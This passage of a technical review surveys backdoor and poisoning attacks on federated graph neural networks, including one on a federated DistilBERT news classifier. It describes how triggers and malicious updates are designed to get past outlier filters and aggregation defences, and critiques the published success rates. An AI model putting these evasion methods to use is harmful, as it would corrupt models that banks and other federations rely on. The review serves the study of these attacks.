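The model might instead have learned to respond to any unusually dense patch, whatever its exact connections, because all local triggers came from the same random procedure and had the same size and density. Testing the finished model on a random subgraph that no client had trained on would help distinguish these explanations. If that subgraph also activated the backdoor, a defender would be wrong to look for one specific pattern.

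The distributed attack showed a similar effect. On NCI1 and TRIANGLES, the local triggers mostly did about as well as the global trigger. On the protein data, the global trigger did at least as well as any local one, although no client had trained on a graph that contained the whole trigger.

With a third malicious client, the larger global trigger made the centralised attack more successful in the original experiments, though its local triggers did no better or even worse. On the social networks, the larger global trigger made the attack notably less successful. Xu and colleagues suggest limited model capacity as the reason in both cases, but this is a weak explanation because it would account for a rise as easily as a fall.

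### Opt-GDBA: triggers fitted to each graph

A random subgraph is chosen without regard to the graph it is inserted into. It may land on accounts that hardly affect the model's decision, so the attacker needs a larger trigger or more poisoned data. GTA, an early attack on non-federated GNNs, replaced the fixed trigger with a generator, a second neural network that produces a different trigger for each input. According to a survey by Yang and colleagues, GTA trains the generator and the model together.

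The difficulty is that the best trigger depends on the model, and the model depends on the triggers in its training data. Write $g_\phi(x)$ for the trigger that a generator with weights $\phi$ produces for graph $x$, and $\theta$ for the weights of the model $f$. The attacker wants

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{x} \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(x + g_\phi(x)),\, y_t\big)$$

where $\theta^*$ is the result of training on clean graphs $D_c$ and poisoned graphs $D_p$:

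$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \sum_{x\in D_p} \ell\big(f_\theta(x + g_\phi(x)),\, y_t\big)$$

The second formula describes ordinary training on poisoned data, and the first describes choosing the triggers that work best on the resulting model. Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model after every small change to the generator. The practical approach is to alternate between improving the model a little with the generator fixed and improving the generator a little with the model fixed.

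Yang, Li and colleagues, whose bank example appears in earlier sections, applied this idea to federated learning in an attack called Opt-GDBA. Like the distributed attack of Xu and colleagues, it uses several malicious clients and targets graph classification. Its generator processes each graph in three stages.

- **Importance.** It gives every node a score for how important the node is, using the node's features and its connections.
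- **Location.** It uses the scores to decide which nodes the trigger will occupy, so the trigger no longer lands at random.
- **Shape.** It learns how to connect the chosen nodes, instead of drawing the edges by chance.

A malicious bank would start each round from the global model it has just downloaded. It would train this model on a mixture of clean and triggered graphs, adjust the generator to the updated model, and repeat. It would send only the model's weights to the server and keep the generator, which it would need later to work out which payments a particular customer should make.

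Because a malicious client receives the real model every round, it can train the generator on that model rather than on a substitute. If honest clients' training weakens the backdoor, the malicious client can adapt the generator to the changed model.

In their main experiments, Yang, Li and colleagues used 40 clients on most datasets. A fifth of the clients were malicious and poisoned half of their graphs with four-node triggers. If all clients held equally many graphs, a tenth of all training graphs would be poisoned. The same calculation gives 8% for Xu and colleagues, who used two malicious clients out of five. Both are sizable intrusions. In a federation of 13 institutions, like the one in Swift's trial, a fifth of the clients would be two or three colluding banks.

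With triggers customised to each graph, Opt-GDBA reached a backdoor accuracy of 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the dataset, while random triggers distributed over the malicious clients reached 0.40 to 0.63. Both attacks use several malicious clients, so this comparison is better evidence about trigger design than the one between centralised and distributed attacks. It suggests that the weak results for random triggers came largely from the triggers themselves rather than from a natural resistance of graph models.

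Yang, Li and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor lasts by continuing training after the attack for 200 rounds in which no client used poisoned data. They describe the attack as persistent, although the backdoor weakened in some settings.

The backdoor may persist for the same reason as in the image tests of Dao and colleagues, where the most durable triggers resembled natural features of the target class. A generator that searches for ways to push a graph towards "legitimate" could easily find such features. But some of the image triggers also fooled models that had never been poisoned, so a high success rate after 200 clean rounds is convincing evidence of a lasting backdoor only if the same triggers do much worse on an unpoisoned model.

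Liu and colleagues, who propose a rival attack in *Hide and Find*, write that existing attacks have low success rates and require a lot of computation, and that defences easily detect them and smooth them out.

### Triggers attached to single nodes

In node classification, the attacker wants the model to mislabel one account in a large network, not a whole graph, and usually attaches a few new nodes to that account. Dai, Lin and colleagues point out in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) that this is more realistic than changing links between existing users, whom the attacker doesn't control. For example, the attacker would create fake accounts on a social network and link them to the target, or open accounts on a payment network and send the target money.

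A trigger can also affect surrounding nodes. GTA's version for this task is designed to give the target label to every node that the trigger can reach through the GNN's layers.

The best-known triggers for node classification come from work outside federated learning and were designed for an attacker who can see the training data but doesn't know the model. A malicious bank is in roughly the opposite position, because it has the whole model but only its own part of the data. The triggers differ mainly in how their designers try to keep them from standing out.

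SBA's random subgraphs also work as triggers on nodes, but they need many poisoned examples. Dai and colleagues tested SBA and GTA on a large citation network with three-node triggers. With 80 poisoned nodes, SBA succeeded less than 0.1% of the time and GTA 37.4%. GTA needed 2,400 poisoned nodes to reach 94.8%.

Dai and colleagues also found an easy way to remove both kinds of trigger. In most real networks, connected nodes tend to be similar (homophily), but fake nodes often break this pattern. Deleting the 10% of edges that joined the least similar nodes cut GTA's success rate from 94.8% to 1.4%, and that of one version of SBA from 70.8% to 31.2%. GTA trains its generator only for attack success, with no penalty for producing very unusual features.

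Their own attack, UGBA, changes two things. It chooses which nodes to poison, picking representative ones from different clusters so that it doesn't waste triggers on near-duplicates. It also requires similarity along every edge that the attacker adds:

$$\min_{(u,v)\in E_B} \text{sim}(u,v) \ge T$$

$E_B$ contains the edges inside the trigger and the edge that attaches it to the target. The function $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of the two nodes' features, and $T$ is a fairly high threshold.

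Cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists of numbers, not their magnitude. Suppose an account has features (1, 2) and the attacker attaches a fake account with features (10, 20). Their cosine similarity is 1, although every value in the fake account is ten times larger. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, found that UGBA's generator produced nodes with very large feature values, because a model memorises outliers more easily and cosine similarity does not measure magnitude.

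They tested how much this matters on PubMed, a standard dataset for node classification, with 40 poisoned nodes. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct its input, and it reconstructs ordinary nodes better than unusual ones, so they removed the 3% of samples it reconstructed worst. The table gives the attack success rates before and after this removal. SBA has two rows because they tested two versions of it.

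| Attack | No defence | Outliers removed |
|---|---|---|
| SBA-Samp | 30.4% | 29.6% |
| SBA-Gen | 32.0% | 31.7% |
| GTA | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| UGBA | 92.3% | 0.0% |

The random triggers survived because their features have a similar average and spread to the clean ones, but they hadn't worked well in the first place. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes SBA as weak and easy to notice. "Easy to notice" fits the edge-deletion test but not this one, so whether a trigger is noticeable depends on the test.

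DPGBA, proposed by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, tries to achieve a high success rate with triggers whose features look ordinary. It trains a detector to distinguish trigger nodes from clean nodes, and trains the generator to fool that detector. The backdoor would normally be weaker without outlier features, so DPGBA also encourages the model to memorise the triggers and pushes the internal representations of poisoned nodes towards those of the target class.

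*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) measured how similar nodes are to their neighbours and found that DPGBA's trigger nodes, like GTA's, were clearly less similar than clean nodes. UGBA's trigger nodes, which were designed to imitate this similarity, came closer to the clean level but stayed below it. However, UGBA fails the outlier test that DPGBA was designed to pass. So far, each design has mainly evaded the specific check that detected the one before it.

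### What has to look ordinary in a federation

In their tests, both Dai and colleagues and Zhang, Lin and colleagues clean the training graph before training. In a federation, no one outside the malicious bank can clean its graph, because the graph never leaves the bank. The attacker can therefore train with triggers as unusual as it likes, as long as the resulting update looks normal to the server.

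An inconspicuous trigger helps later, when the attacker wants a real customer to pass. If that customer belongs to an honest bank, the trigger has to appear in that bank's records, and the bank can delete suspicious edges or flag outliers before it runs the model. A generator trained at one bank has learned only what ordinary accounts look like there, so if the banks' customers differ a lot, another bank's filter may well flag the trigger.

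Liu and colleagues' *Bkd-FedGNN* benchmark of federated attacks includes GTA and UGBA alongside several kinds of random subgraph. It treats generating a trigger and injecting it as separate steps, so for node classification it also compares random trigger placement with placement based on the nodes' number of connections or on clusters.

Lu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *FGLBA*, argue that simply transferring existing attacks in this way neglects the effectiveness of the triggers and the stealth of the malicious models. To make the triggers effective, a generator creates one for each target node from the node's features and its neighbourhood, much as in GTA. For stealth, the malicious clients jointly optimise their local models so that their updates get past the server's defences. This makes FGLBA a model poisoning attack, whereas the attacks of Xu and colleagues only alter the training data.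 The constrain-and-scale method of Bagdasaryan and colleagues also makes stealth part of the training objective, but FGLBA spreads the work over several clients and adapts the triggers to the stealthy models as training goes on.

Lu and colleagues report that FGLBA outperformed every attack they compared it with on four real-world datasets and bypassed six defences. However, it is more demanding to carry out. Fiorentino (2025), in *Clean-label backdoor attack against Federated Graph Learning for node classification*, criticises earlier attacks for needing either a complex trigger generator or collaboration, and FGLBA needs both. Two dishonest banks could run the distributed attack of Xu and colleagues after agreeing on a target label, but to run FGLBA they would also have to coordinate their training.

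## Can an attack work without relabelled data, without labels or without any data?

In most of the attacks described so far, a malicious client edits its own training graphs and gives them false labels. Several newer attacks skip one or more of these steps. They often succeed, but each requires something else, such as access to the finished model or to other clients' updates. Some of them don't plant a backdoor.

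### Poisoning without false labels

In *Hide and Find*, Liu and colleagues propose FedShift, in which malicious clients don't change any labels. They argue that earlier attacks are weak because false labels teach the model a crude shortcut from trigger to label. FedShift needs only gray-box access and has two stages, one before federated training and one after.

In the first stage, a malicious bank trains a GNN on its own customers. It uses this local model to compute a representation of each whole graph, the list of numbers just before the final classification step. It then trains a generator that slightly changes the features of a few accounts in a graph but leaves the payments alone. The generator works on the accounts with the highest clustering coefficient, which is the share of pairs of an account's trading partners that also trade with each other. It minimises

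$$\mathcal{L}_{1} = \lambda_{\text{dist}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} + \lambda_{\text{homo}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{homo}} + \lambda_{\text{ce}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}$$

where the $\lambda$s set the balance between three terms.

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} = 1 - \cos(z, c)$ pulls the altered graph towards the target class. Here $z$ is the altered graph's representation. The bank sorts its target-class graphs into a few clusters, and $c$ is the centre of the nearest one.
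- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{homo}}$ penalises edges between accounts with dissimilar features, much as UGBA does.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}$ is the local model's error in giving the altered graph its true label. It rises as the graph nears the decision boundary, so it keeps the graph on its original side.

After the change, the local model still labels the fraudulent customer "fraudulent", but with less confidence. The bank alters the graphs that were originally farthest from the "legitimate" ones and trains on them with their true labels.

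The second stage begins when the global model is finished. The attacker freezes that model and goes on training the generator with a new objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{2} = \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(x'),\, y_t\big) + \lambda_{\text{homo}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{homo}}$$

Here $x'$ is the altered graph and $f_{\theta^*}$ is the finished global model. Without the term that kept the graph from crossing the boundary, the generator now pushes it across. In the final attack, several malicious clients combine their changes in one graph.

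Liu and colleagues tested FedShift on six datasets. In one, which is close to the bank example, each graph contains the transactions around an account on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and the model has to detect phishing and hacking. The table gives attack success rates when the malicious clients altered a tenth of their graphs.

| Dataset | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins (DD) | 41% | 73% |
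| Anti-cancer compounds (NCI109) | 42% | 77% |
| Mutagenic molecules | 63% | 69% |
| Toxic molecules (FRANKENSTEIN) | 51% | 99% |
| Ethereum accounts | 72% | 99% |
| Fake news (Gossipcop) | 98% | 99% |

The malicious clients can also keep adjusting the generator to the global model during training. With both stages in place, this adjustment made little difference on most datasets but lowered the success rate on NCI109 to 69%. Liu and colleagues don't explain why the same full attack reached 95–98% on NCI109 in the main tests, with the same share of altered graphs and features.

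The first stage may not plant a backdoor. The bank trains on altered fraudulent graphs labelled "fraudulent", which should teach the model to keep calling such graphs fraudulent. To make the model link a trigger with "legitimate" without using false labels, an attacker would more naturally put the trigger on customers who really are legitimate.

### Backdoor or adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input altered to make an untampered model give a wrong answer. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *NI-GDBA*, designed such an attack on federated graph models. The malicious clients train honestly on clean data. Once the global model is finished, they use their own graphs to train a generator of small input changes that make the model give the target label.

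The full title of that paper describes NI-GDBA as a "non-intrusive distributed backdoor attack". All four of its designers later worked on *Hide and Find*, which classes it as an adversarial attack. The later description is better, because a backdoor is behaviour planted in a model, and NI-GDBA doesn't plant any. The server can't detect the attack by inspecting updates, since the attacker sends honest ones. Anyone with a copy of the finished model and some suitable graphs could carry out the same attack without having joined the federation.

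FedShift is harder to classify. Liu and colleagues do not report trying the altered graphs on an unpoisoned model, which is the obvious test, as with Opt-GDBA's triggers. Even the success rates for the first stage alone might not reflect a backdoor, because a change that stops just short of the decision boundary in the bank's local model can cross the boundary in the global model.

NI-GDBA is a rough substitute for this test because it attacks a model that nobody has poisoned. When 5% of clients were malicious, it matched FedShift on four of the six datasets, with success rates of 95% or more. One of those four results, for the mutagenic molecules, is doubtful because the two attacks have exactly the same success rate and clean accuracy, while NI-GDBA reached only 12% and 29% in the tests with larger malicious shares. This may be a copying error.

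On the other two datasets, FedShift was ahead by 14 and 30 percentage points. This gap may come from the poisoned training data or from the search itself, because FedShift starts from a generator it has already trained and NI-GDBA starts from scratch. Liu and colleagues found that starting from the trained generator cut the training epochs needed for the same success rate by over 90%. Running FedShift's trained generator against an unpoisoned model would show how much each factor contributes.

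FedShift also lost at most 4 percentage points when the malicious share of clients fell from 20% to 5%. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that its backdoor resists averaging. But if the attack depends mainly on changes found after the last round, averaging would have little effect on it anyway. The same doubt applies to its success against Krum, Bulyan and FoolsGold, three aggregation rules meant to limit malicious updates, because the decisive step comes after they are applied.

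The attack on vertical federated learning by Chen and colleagues has a similar structure. The malicious client first alters its training features so that the server's model relies more on that client's data. It then trains a substitute model and uses it to find harmful changes to the inputs at test time. Chen and colleagues call this a "hybrid" adversarial attack, a term that would also fit FedShift.

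### A backdoor with four known labels

In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different data about the same customers. Suppose a bank, a social network and an online shop want to predict who will repay a loan. The bank has the repayment labels, the social network has the friendships, and the shop has the purchases. Each party trains its own GNN, called a bottom model, on its own features and edges.

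1. Each party $k$ computes a representation $H_i^k$ of every customer $i$ and sends it to the bank.
2. The bank feeds all the representations of a customer into a top model, which predicts the label: $\hat{y}_i = T(H_i^1, \ldots, H_i^K)$.
3. The bank compares the predictions with the true labels, improves the top model, and sends each party the gradients for its representations.
4. Each party uses these gradients to improve its bottom model.

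The bank never averages the parties' weights, so model replacement and the other attacks on averaging don't apply. A malicious shop can't relabel customers either, because only the bank has labels. In *Backdoor Attack on Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network Learning*, Yang, Chen and colleagues designed a backdoor called BVG for this situation. It needs almost no labels, but the shop has to know of a few customers who have the target label (four in the main experiments). Yang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could buy this information.

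Every party knows the full list of customers, so the shop can't attach fake ones as a trigger. BVG changes features instead, both those of the chosen customer and those of the surrounding customers:

$$a(x, \delta) = (x_0 + \delta_0,\; X_1 + \delta_1,\; \ldots,\; X_M + \delta_M)$$

Here $x_0$ contains the chosen customer's features, and $X_m$ contains the features of everyone $m$ steps away. All customers at the same distance get the same change $\delta_m$. Yang and colleagues call this a multi-hop trigger. As in any GNN, changes to the neighbours also shift the chosen customer's representation.

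In every epoch, the shop adds the current trigger to the four customers it knows about and sends their representations as usual. The bank trains on them with their true label, which is already the target label, so the model learns to associate the trigger with that label. The gradients that come back also tell the shop how to improve the trigger:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_\delta \ell)\big)$$

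$\ell$ is the error between the model's predictions for the triggered customers and the target label, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ keeps the trigger's size at or below $\varepsilon$.

With only four examples, a backdoor can work well in one epoch and fail in the next. The shop can't see the model's predictions during training, so it instead measures how similar the representations of its triggered customers are to each other, on the assumption that a working trigger makes them nearly alike. If the similarity is too low, the shop returns to the bottom model and trigger it had before that epoch.

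Yang and colleagues tested BVG with three kinds of GNN on the citation networks Cora, Cora-ML and PubMed, dividing the features and edges equally between two parties. BVG succeeded 99.1–100% of the time, compared with 87.0–99.3% for VILLAIN, an attack designed for vertical learning without graphs. With three or four parties, BVG's success rate fell slightly. Clean accuracy under BVG was never more than a percentage point below that under the best competing attack, but the comparison doesn't include an unattacked model, so it doesn't measure how much BVG lowers accuracy.

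BVG fits the definition of a backdoor better than FedShift does, because the bank's model trains on triggered examples that carry the target label. However, the shop also fits the trigger to the model, so the trigger might still have some effect on a model that was never trained on it. One competing attack in the tests was purely adversarial and succeeded only 16–51% of the time. That suggests poisoning matters, although the competing attack had to be developed on a substitute model.

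The bank has few ways to defend itself. As in the horizontal arrangement, it can't clean the attacker's graph. Yang and colleagues tried adding noise to the gradients and sending only the largest ones. These measures are meant to stop parties from inferring labels, which BVG doesn't do, and they barely affected the attack. Pruning suspicious neurons mainly reduced clean accuracy. Adding noise to the representations weakened the backdoor but also lowered the model's accuracy.

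BVG's backdoor is also easier to activate after training than one in a transaction graph, where someone has to make real payments to create the trigger. A shop in a vertical federation supplies part of the input for every prediction, so it only has to edit its own records.

### Forging an update out of other clients' updates

An attacker with no training data can still send the server a list of weights. It could send random numbers, but these would look nothing like the honest updates. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning*, assume that the attacker can intercept the models that honest clients upload, and use those as raw material. Their attacker wants the global model to perform as badly as possible while its own model stays close to the global one:

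$$\max_{w_a} F(w_g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w_a - w_g\rVert \le d$$

Here $w_a$ is the malicious model, $w_g$ is the global model that results from including it, $F$ is the global model's training error, and $d$ is a distance that the server would tolerate.

The attack uses a graph in which each node is one client's entire model and each edge records the cosine similarity between two of these models. The attacker proceeds in four steps.

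1. It stacks the intercepted models in a matrix $M$, one per row, and their similarities in a matrix $A$.
2. It trains a graph autoencoder, a GNN that compresses a graph and reconstructs it, to output an altered similarity matrix $\hat{A}$. The training objective rewards damage to the global model and penalises distance from it.
3. It computes the Laplacian matrix $\mathrm{diag}(A) - A$ and collects its eigenvectors in a matrix $B$. The product $S = B^{-1}M$ then describes the content of the models separately from the relations between them.
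4. It computes $\hat{B}$ from $\hat{A}$ in the same way, recombines the parts as $\hat{M} = \hat{B}S$, and sends one row of $\hat{M}$ to the server.

Substituting $S$ gives $\hat{M} = \hat{B}B^{-1}M$, so the malicious model is a weighted mixture of the models in $M$. This helps explain why it looks ordinary. It also makes a backdoor unlikely, because none of the honest models links a trigger to a target label.

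Li and colleagues attacked simple classifiers called support vector machines, which sorted images into ten classes. With 15 honest devices, average accuracy fell by about 20% on handwritten digits, 37% on pictures of clothing and 12% on CIFAR-10. In a test with five devices, the malicious model was closer to the global model than the honest ones were. A server that discards the most distant models would therefore discard honest ones first, though it might detect that one client's model was always unusually close.

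A later version of the attack, in *Leverage Variational Graph Representation For Model Poisoning on Federated Learning* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), builds a different graph, in which each node is a single weight and each edge records how similar two weights are across the intercepted models. Its autoencoder is variational, meaning that it maps each node to a probability distribution instead of a single point. Increasing the number of intercepted models from one to 25 lowered average accuracy by 25% to 32%, depending on the dataset. Li and colleagues say that the attack still works with one intercepted model, but less well. This makes sense, because each weight is then a single number, and the cosine similarity of two single numbers can only be 1 or −1. The attack's only stated objective is to lower accuracy.

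"Graph" attacks in federated learning are therefore of two different kinds. In one, the victim is a graph neural network, as in the bank example. In the other, the attacker uses a graph neural network to forge updates, and the victim can be any model. Success at forging updates for an image classifier is weak evidence of how easily a graph model learns a backdoor.

### A language model that reads business news as sport

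Cai, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models*, used a variational graph autoencoder in an attack called GRMP. It targeted a federation of six clients, two of them malicious. The clients trained DistilBERT, a compact language model, to sort news articles into four categories. The attackers wanted the model to label business articles as sports if they contained words such as "stock" or "profit".

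The attack's success rate rose from under 2% in the early rounds to 60% later, while overall accuracy stayed around 83%. The server compared the directions of the updates but never flagged the malicious ones. GRMP resembles a backdoor more than a general attack on accuracy. The financial words serve as a natural trigger, like the striped cars in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments. However, these words are so common in business news that users would probably notice the errors.

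It isn't clear how GRMP produces this result. Cai and colleagues describe an attacker that maximises damage to the global model and assembles its update from honest ones, but nothing in that procedure refers to sports. If the attackers also trained on relabelled articles, they needed data. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that an attacker can build a backdoor from intercepted updates alone.

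### Who can see the other clients' updates?

All three forgery attacks require the attacker to see individual honest updates, which gray-box access does not allow. Li and colleagues assume wireless devices, whose transmissions a nearby attacker can pick up. They acknowledge that encryption offers some protection, but cite research on breaking it. Banks that upload their models over properly encrypted connections would be much harder to eavesdrop on.

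If the server takes a plain average of $n$ models, a malicious bank can work out the sum of the other banks' models without eavesdropping. If it sent $L_m$ and received $G'$, that sum is $nG' - L_m$. In a federation of two, this is the other bank's model. In a larger one, the malicious bank learns the average of the honest models but not the individual models, and the autoencoder needs the similarities between individual models.

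The assumption is more realistic when there is no central server, because participants exchange updates directly and an attacker can receive its neighbours' models without intercepting anything. *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2026) describes an attack on such decentralised systems, in which the attacker uses a graph neural network to modify the updates of neighbouring participants.

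## How often do the attacks succeed, and how realistic are the tests?

Published success rates for backdoors in federated graph models range from about 1% to 100%, even when the server simply averages the clients' updates and has no defence. Much of this range comes from how researchers set up their tests. The table compares six sets of results on graph classification. The third column is the share of clients that were malicious multiplied by the share of graphs each of them poisoned, assuming all clients hold the same number of graphs.

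| Test | Malicious clients | Poisoned share of all training graphs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-GDBA, tested by Yang and colleagues, who designed it | 8 of 40 | 10% | 78–99% |
| Opt-GDBA, re-tested in *Hide and Find* | 4 of 20 | 2% | 3–94% |
| Opt-GDBA, re-tested in *Hide and Find* | 4 of 80 | 0.5% | 4–36% |
| Random triggers, Xu and colleagues | 20 of 100 | 4% | 2–20% |
| Random triggers, Xu and colleagues | 5 of 100 | 1% | 2–7% |
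| Fifteen attacks, *Bkd-FedGNN* | 1 of 5 | 2% | up to 82% |

Both teams that tested Opt-GDBA halved the number of clients on their smallest dataset.

### The *Bkd-FedGNN* benchmark

The broadest of these tests is the *Bkd-FedGNN* benchmark. Liu and colleagues ran 1,725 configurations five times each. Of these, 585 covered every combination of five trigger types, three ways of placing the trigger, three GNNs and 13 datasets. The other 1,140 varied one setting at a time. Seven of the datasets are for node classification and contain citations, co-authors or products that Amazon customers bought together. The other six are for graph classification and contain molecules, proteins or synthetic graphs.

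By default, there are five clients, and all take part in every round. One is malicious and poisons a tenth of its data from the first round on. Its trigger has three nodes in node classification. In graph classification, the trigger usually has a tenth as many nodes as the average graph.

In Liu and colleagues' main results, which are for GCN, most node-level attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The best graph-level attack succeeded 82.24% of the time. It used a trigger generated with the "small-world" random-graph model and placed on nodes with high clustering scores. GTA, which fits a trigger to each graph, succeeded only 13.87% of the time when the trigger was placed at random.

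These rates apply to the malicious client's data. On the honest clients' data, Liu and colleagues give 24.52% as an example for node classification and 61.86% for graph classification, so node-level attacks go from having the higher success rate to having the lower one. A node-level attack that looks almost perfect at the malicious bank may work on only about a quarter of triggered accounts at other banks.

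The way Liu and colleagues measured success may explain part of this gap. The formulas in their 2023 version apply each client's own copy of the model to that client's data. If they ran the tests this way, the malicious client's score comes from a copy it has just trained on poisoned examples, before averaging dilutes the backdoor. Xu and colleagues test the global model instead. The rate for honest clients is therefore the better one to compare with other studies.

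### Which settings mattered most

In graph classification, the trigger made the biggest difference. Larger triggers worked better on all three GNNs, and changing the combination of trigger type and position could raise the success rate from 14% to 82%. In node classification these choices mattered little, because a three-node trigger already worked most of the time.

The best type of trigger also depended on the task. Triggers fitted to the data usually did better in node classification, but ready-made random triggers did better on most graph classification datasets. The strong result for small-world triggers is a little surprising, because Xu and colleagues had chosen a different random-graph model based on earlier work that found it more effective than the small-world one.

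Starting the attack later in training usually lowered the success rate. Liu and colleagues tried starting points up to halfway through training and concluded that an attack can begin at any stage.

For several other settings, Liu and colleagues' conclusions don't match their results. They conclude in the 2025 version that non-IID data and additional malicious clients both help the attacker. But they also report that node-level attacks worked better on IID data, and that additional malicious clients lowered the success rate for GraphSAGE in node classification and for GCN in graph classification. In the 2023 version, node-level success falls across all datasets as the number of malicious clients grows, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that averaging dilutes an attack.

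Overlap between clients also helps the attacker less consistently across the full set of datasets than an earlier section described. On one network of Amazon products, the success rate dipped when the overlap was 20%, and on one co-author network it hardly changed. The finding about trigger size in graph classification is better supported, since it holds for all three GNNs and Xu and colleagues found the same.

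### The same attack in different hands

Two teams tested Opt-GDBA on the DD protein dataset with 20% of clients malicious, so their results can be compared fairly directly. Yang and colleagues report a success rate of 78% with four-node triggers and 86% when the generator set the trigger size, while Liu and colleagues, who developed FedShift, report 3%.

The most obvious difference is the amount of poisoning. Yang and colleagues' malicious clients poisoned half of their graphs, while those in the re-test poisoned a tenth. DD has only 1,178 graphs, and the FedShift team used 80% of them for training. If the ten clients held equal shares, each had about 94 graphs, and the two malicious ones poisoned about 19 between them. When the team increased the number of clients to 40, the whole federation had only about five poisoned graphs.

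The other differences make it hard to say how much of the gap is due to poisoning. Yang and colleagues trained a GNN called GIN for 200 rounds, while the FedShift team trained one called GAT for 40. The size of the graphs may also matter. DD's graphs have 284 nodes on average, compared with 17 to 58 in the other five datasets of the re-test, and every backdoor attack in the re-test stayed below 10% on DD. The re-test's triggers covered a tenth of each graph's nodes, or about 28 nodes on DD, compared with the four that Yang and colleagues used, so small triggers can't fully explain the low results on DD.

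The next table shows how Opt-GDBA and GTA performed in the re-test when the FedShift team lowered the share of malicious clients by adding honest ones. Because the datasets stayed the same size, each client had fewer graphs, which also reduced the number of poisoned graphs.

| Dataset | Opt-GDBA, 20% malicious | 10% | 5% | GTA, 20% malicious | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins (DD) | 3% | 5% | 9% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
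| Anti-cancer compounds (NCI109) | 84% | 35% | 33% | 98% | 37% | 29% |
| Mutagenic molecules | 56% | 9% | 8% | 99% | 73% | 56% |
| Toxic molecules (FRANKENSTEIN) | 85% | 33% | 25% | 100% | 79% | 28% |
| Ethereum accounts | 16% | 5% | 4% | 99% | 78% | 49% |
| Fake news (Gossipcop) | 94% | 75% | 36% | 100% | 99% | 83% |

In Yang and colleagues' tests, the share of malicious clients mattered much less. With 10% of clients malicious, Opt-GDBA still succeeded 77–99% of the time, depending on the dataset and trigger size. But those clients poisoned about 5% of all training graphs, more than twice the share in the most heavily poisoned re-test. The two sets of results are compatible if Opt-GDBA needs a lot of poisoned data.

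It is more surprising that GTA usually beat Opt-GDBA in the re-test, because GTA is older and wasn't designed for federated learning. Yang and colleagues had compared Opt-GDBA only with random triggers. Opt-GDBA may lose its advantage when poisoned data are scarce, or the FedShift team's version of it may have been weaker than the original. That team was promoting a rival attack and deliberately chose a low level of poisoning, which suits FedShift because it does much of its work after training. I would give the numbers more weight if a team without its own attack had produced them, though none of this makes them wrong.

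GTA's results also vary widely between teams, even with the same nominal amount of poisoning. In the re-test with 20% malicious clients, GTA reached at least 98% on five of six datasets. The 13.87% in *Bkd-FedGNN* came from a test with the same share of malicious clients and the same share of poisoned graphs per client, but that test used GCN instead of GAT and placed the triggers at random.

### A hundred clients

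Xu and colleagues ran most of their tests with five clients, but they also tried 100 on TRIANGLES, their largest dataset. Between 5 and 20 clients were malicious, each with its own random trigger. The attack success rates were:

| GNN | 5% malicious | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 2.03% | 1.39% | 1.06% | 1.95% |
| GAT | 3.91% | 3.65% | 6.97% | 8.01% |
| GraphSAGE | 6.89% | 8.80% | 10.93% | 20.49% |

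A single malicious client that used all the triggers at once never did better than 7.64%.

With 20% of clients malicious, the distributed attack beat chance on TRIANGLES only against GraphSAGE. The dataset has ten classes, so random guessing would produce the target label about 10% of the time. The GCN results show no sign of a working backdoor. Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the attack is still effective with that share of malicious clients is therefore generous.

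These low rates probably have more to do with the share of malicious clients and the dataset than with the number of clients. The distributed attack's success rate held steady with up to 20 clients as long as 40% of them were malicious, but in the 100-client runs at most 20% are. Those runs also use a dataset on which the attack was already weak. The low rates therefore don't show that the same attack would fail on a two-class fraud detector with 100 banks.

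The combined trigger in these runs is also too large to fit into an average graph. Each local trigger has a fifth as many nodes as an average graph, so 20 of them together would have four times as many. With two malicious clients, the combined trigger covers two fifths of an average graph, which is large but possible.

### What counts as a success

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers count. Xu and colleagues insert the trigger only into test graphs that don't already have the target label. Yang and colleagues say that they use all test graphs, which apparently includes those that belong to the target class anyway. If so, their reported rate is

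$$B = q\,a + (1-q)\,s$$

where $q$ is the share of test graphs that already belong to the target class, $a$ is the rate at which the model gives these graphs the target label, and $s$ is the success rate on all other graphs. Only $s$ measures the attack.

If $a = 1$ and the test graphs have the same class mix as DD as a whole (41% and 59%), Opt-GDBA's 78% corresponds to a real success rate of 62% when the target is the smaller class and 47% when it is the larger. Both rates are far above the 3% in the re-test, so the way successes are counted explains only part of the gap between 78% and 3%.

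The correction matters more for weak attacks. Random triggers scored 40% on DD in Yang and colleagues' tests, about what a model without a backdoor would score if it gave the target label to 41% of graphs. Fitted triggers may therefore outperform random ones on DD by more than the published difference, but the random triggers may not have worked at all, which would leave no working attack for comparison.

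Leaving out target-class graphs doesn't completely solve the problem, because in a two-class task every ordinary mistake on the remaining graphs produces the target label. In the FedShift team's tests, the models classified only about 60% of clean graphs correctly on NCI109 and FRANKENSTEIN, whose classes are roughly equal in size. If the mistakes were spread evenly over both classes, an unattacked model would show a "success rate" of about 40%. Opt-GDBA's 25–35% on these datasets with fewer malicious clients may therefore include no backdoor effect. The same caution applies to the 61.86% for honest clients in *Bkd-FedGNN*, since five of that benchmark's six graph-level datasets have two classes, according to its dataset table.

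### The case that the threat is exaggerated

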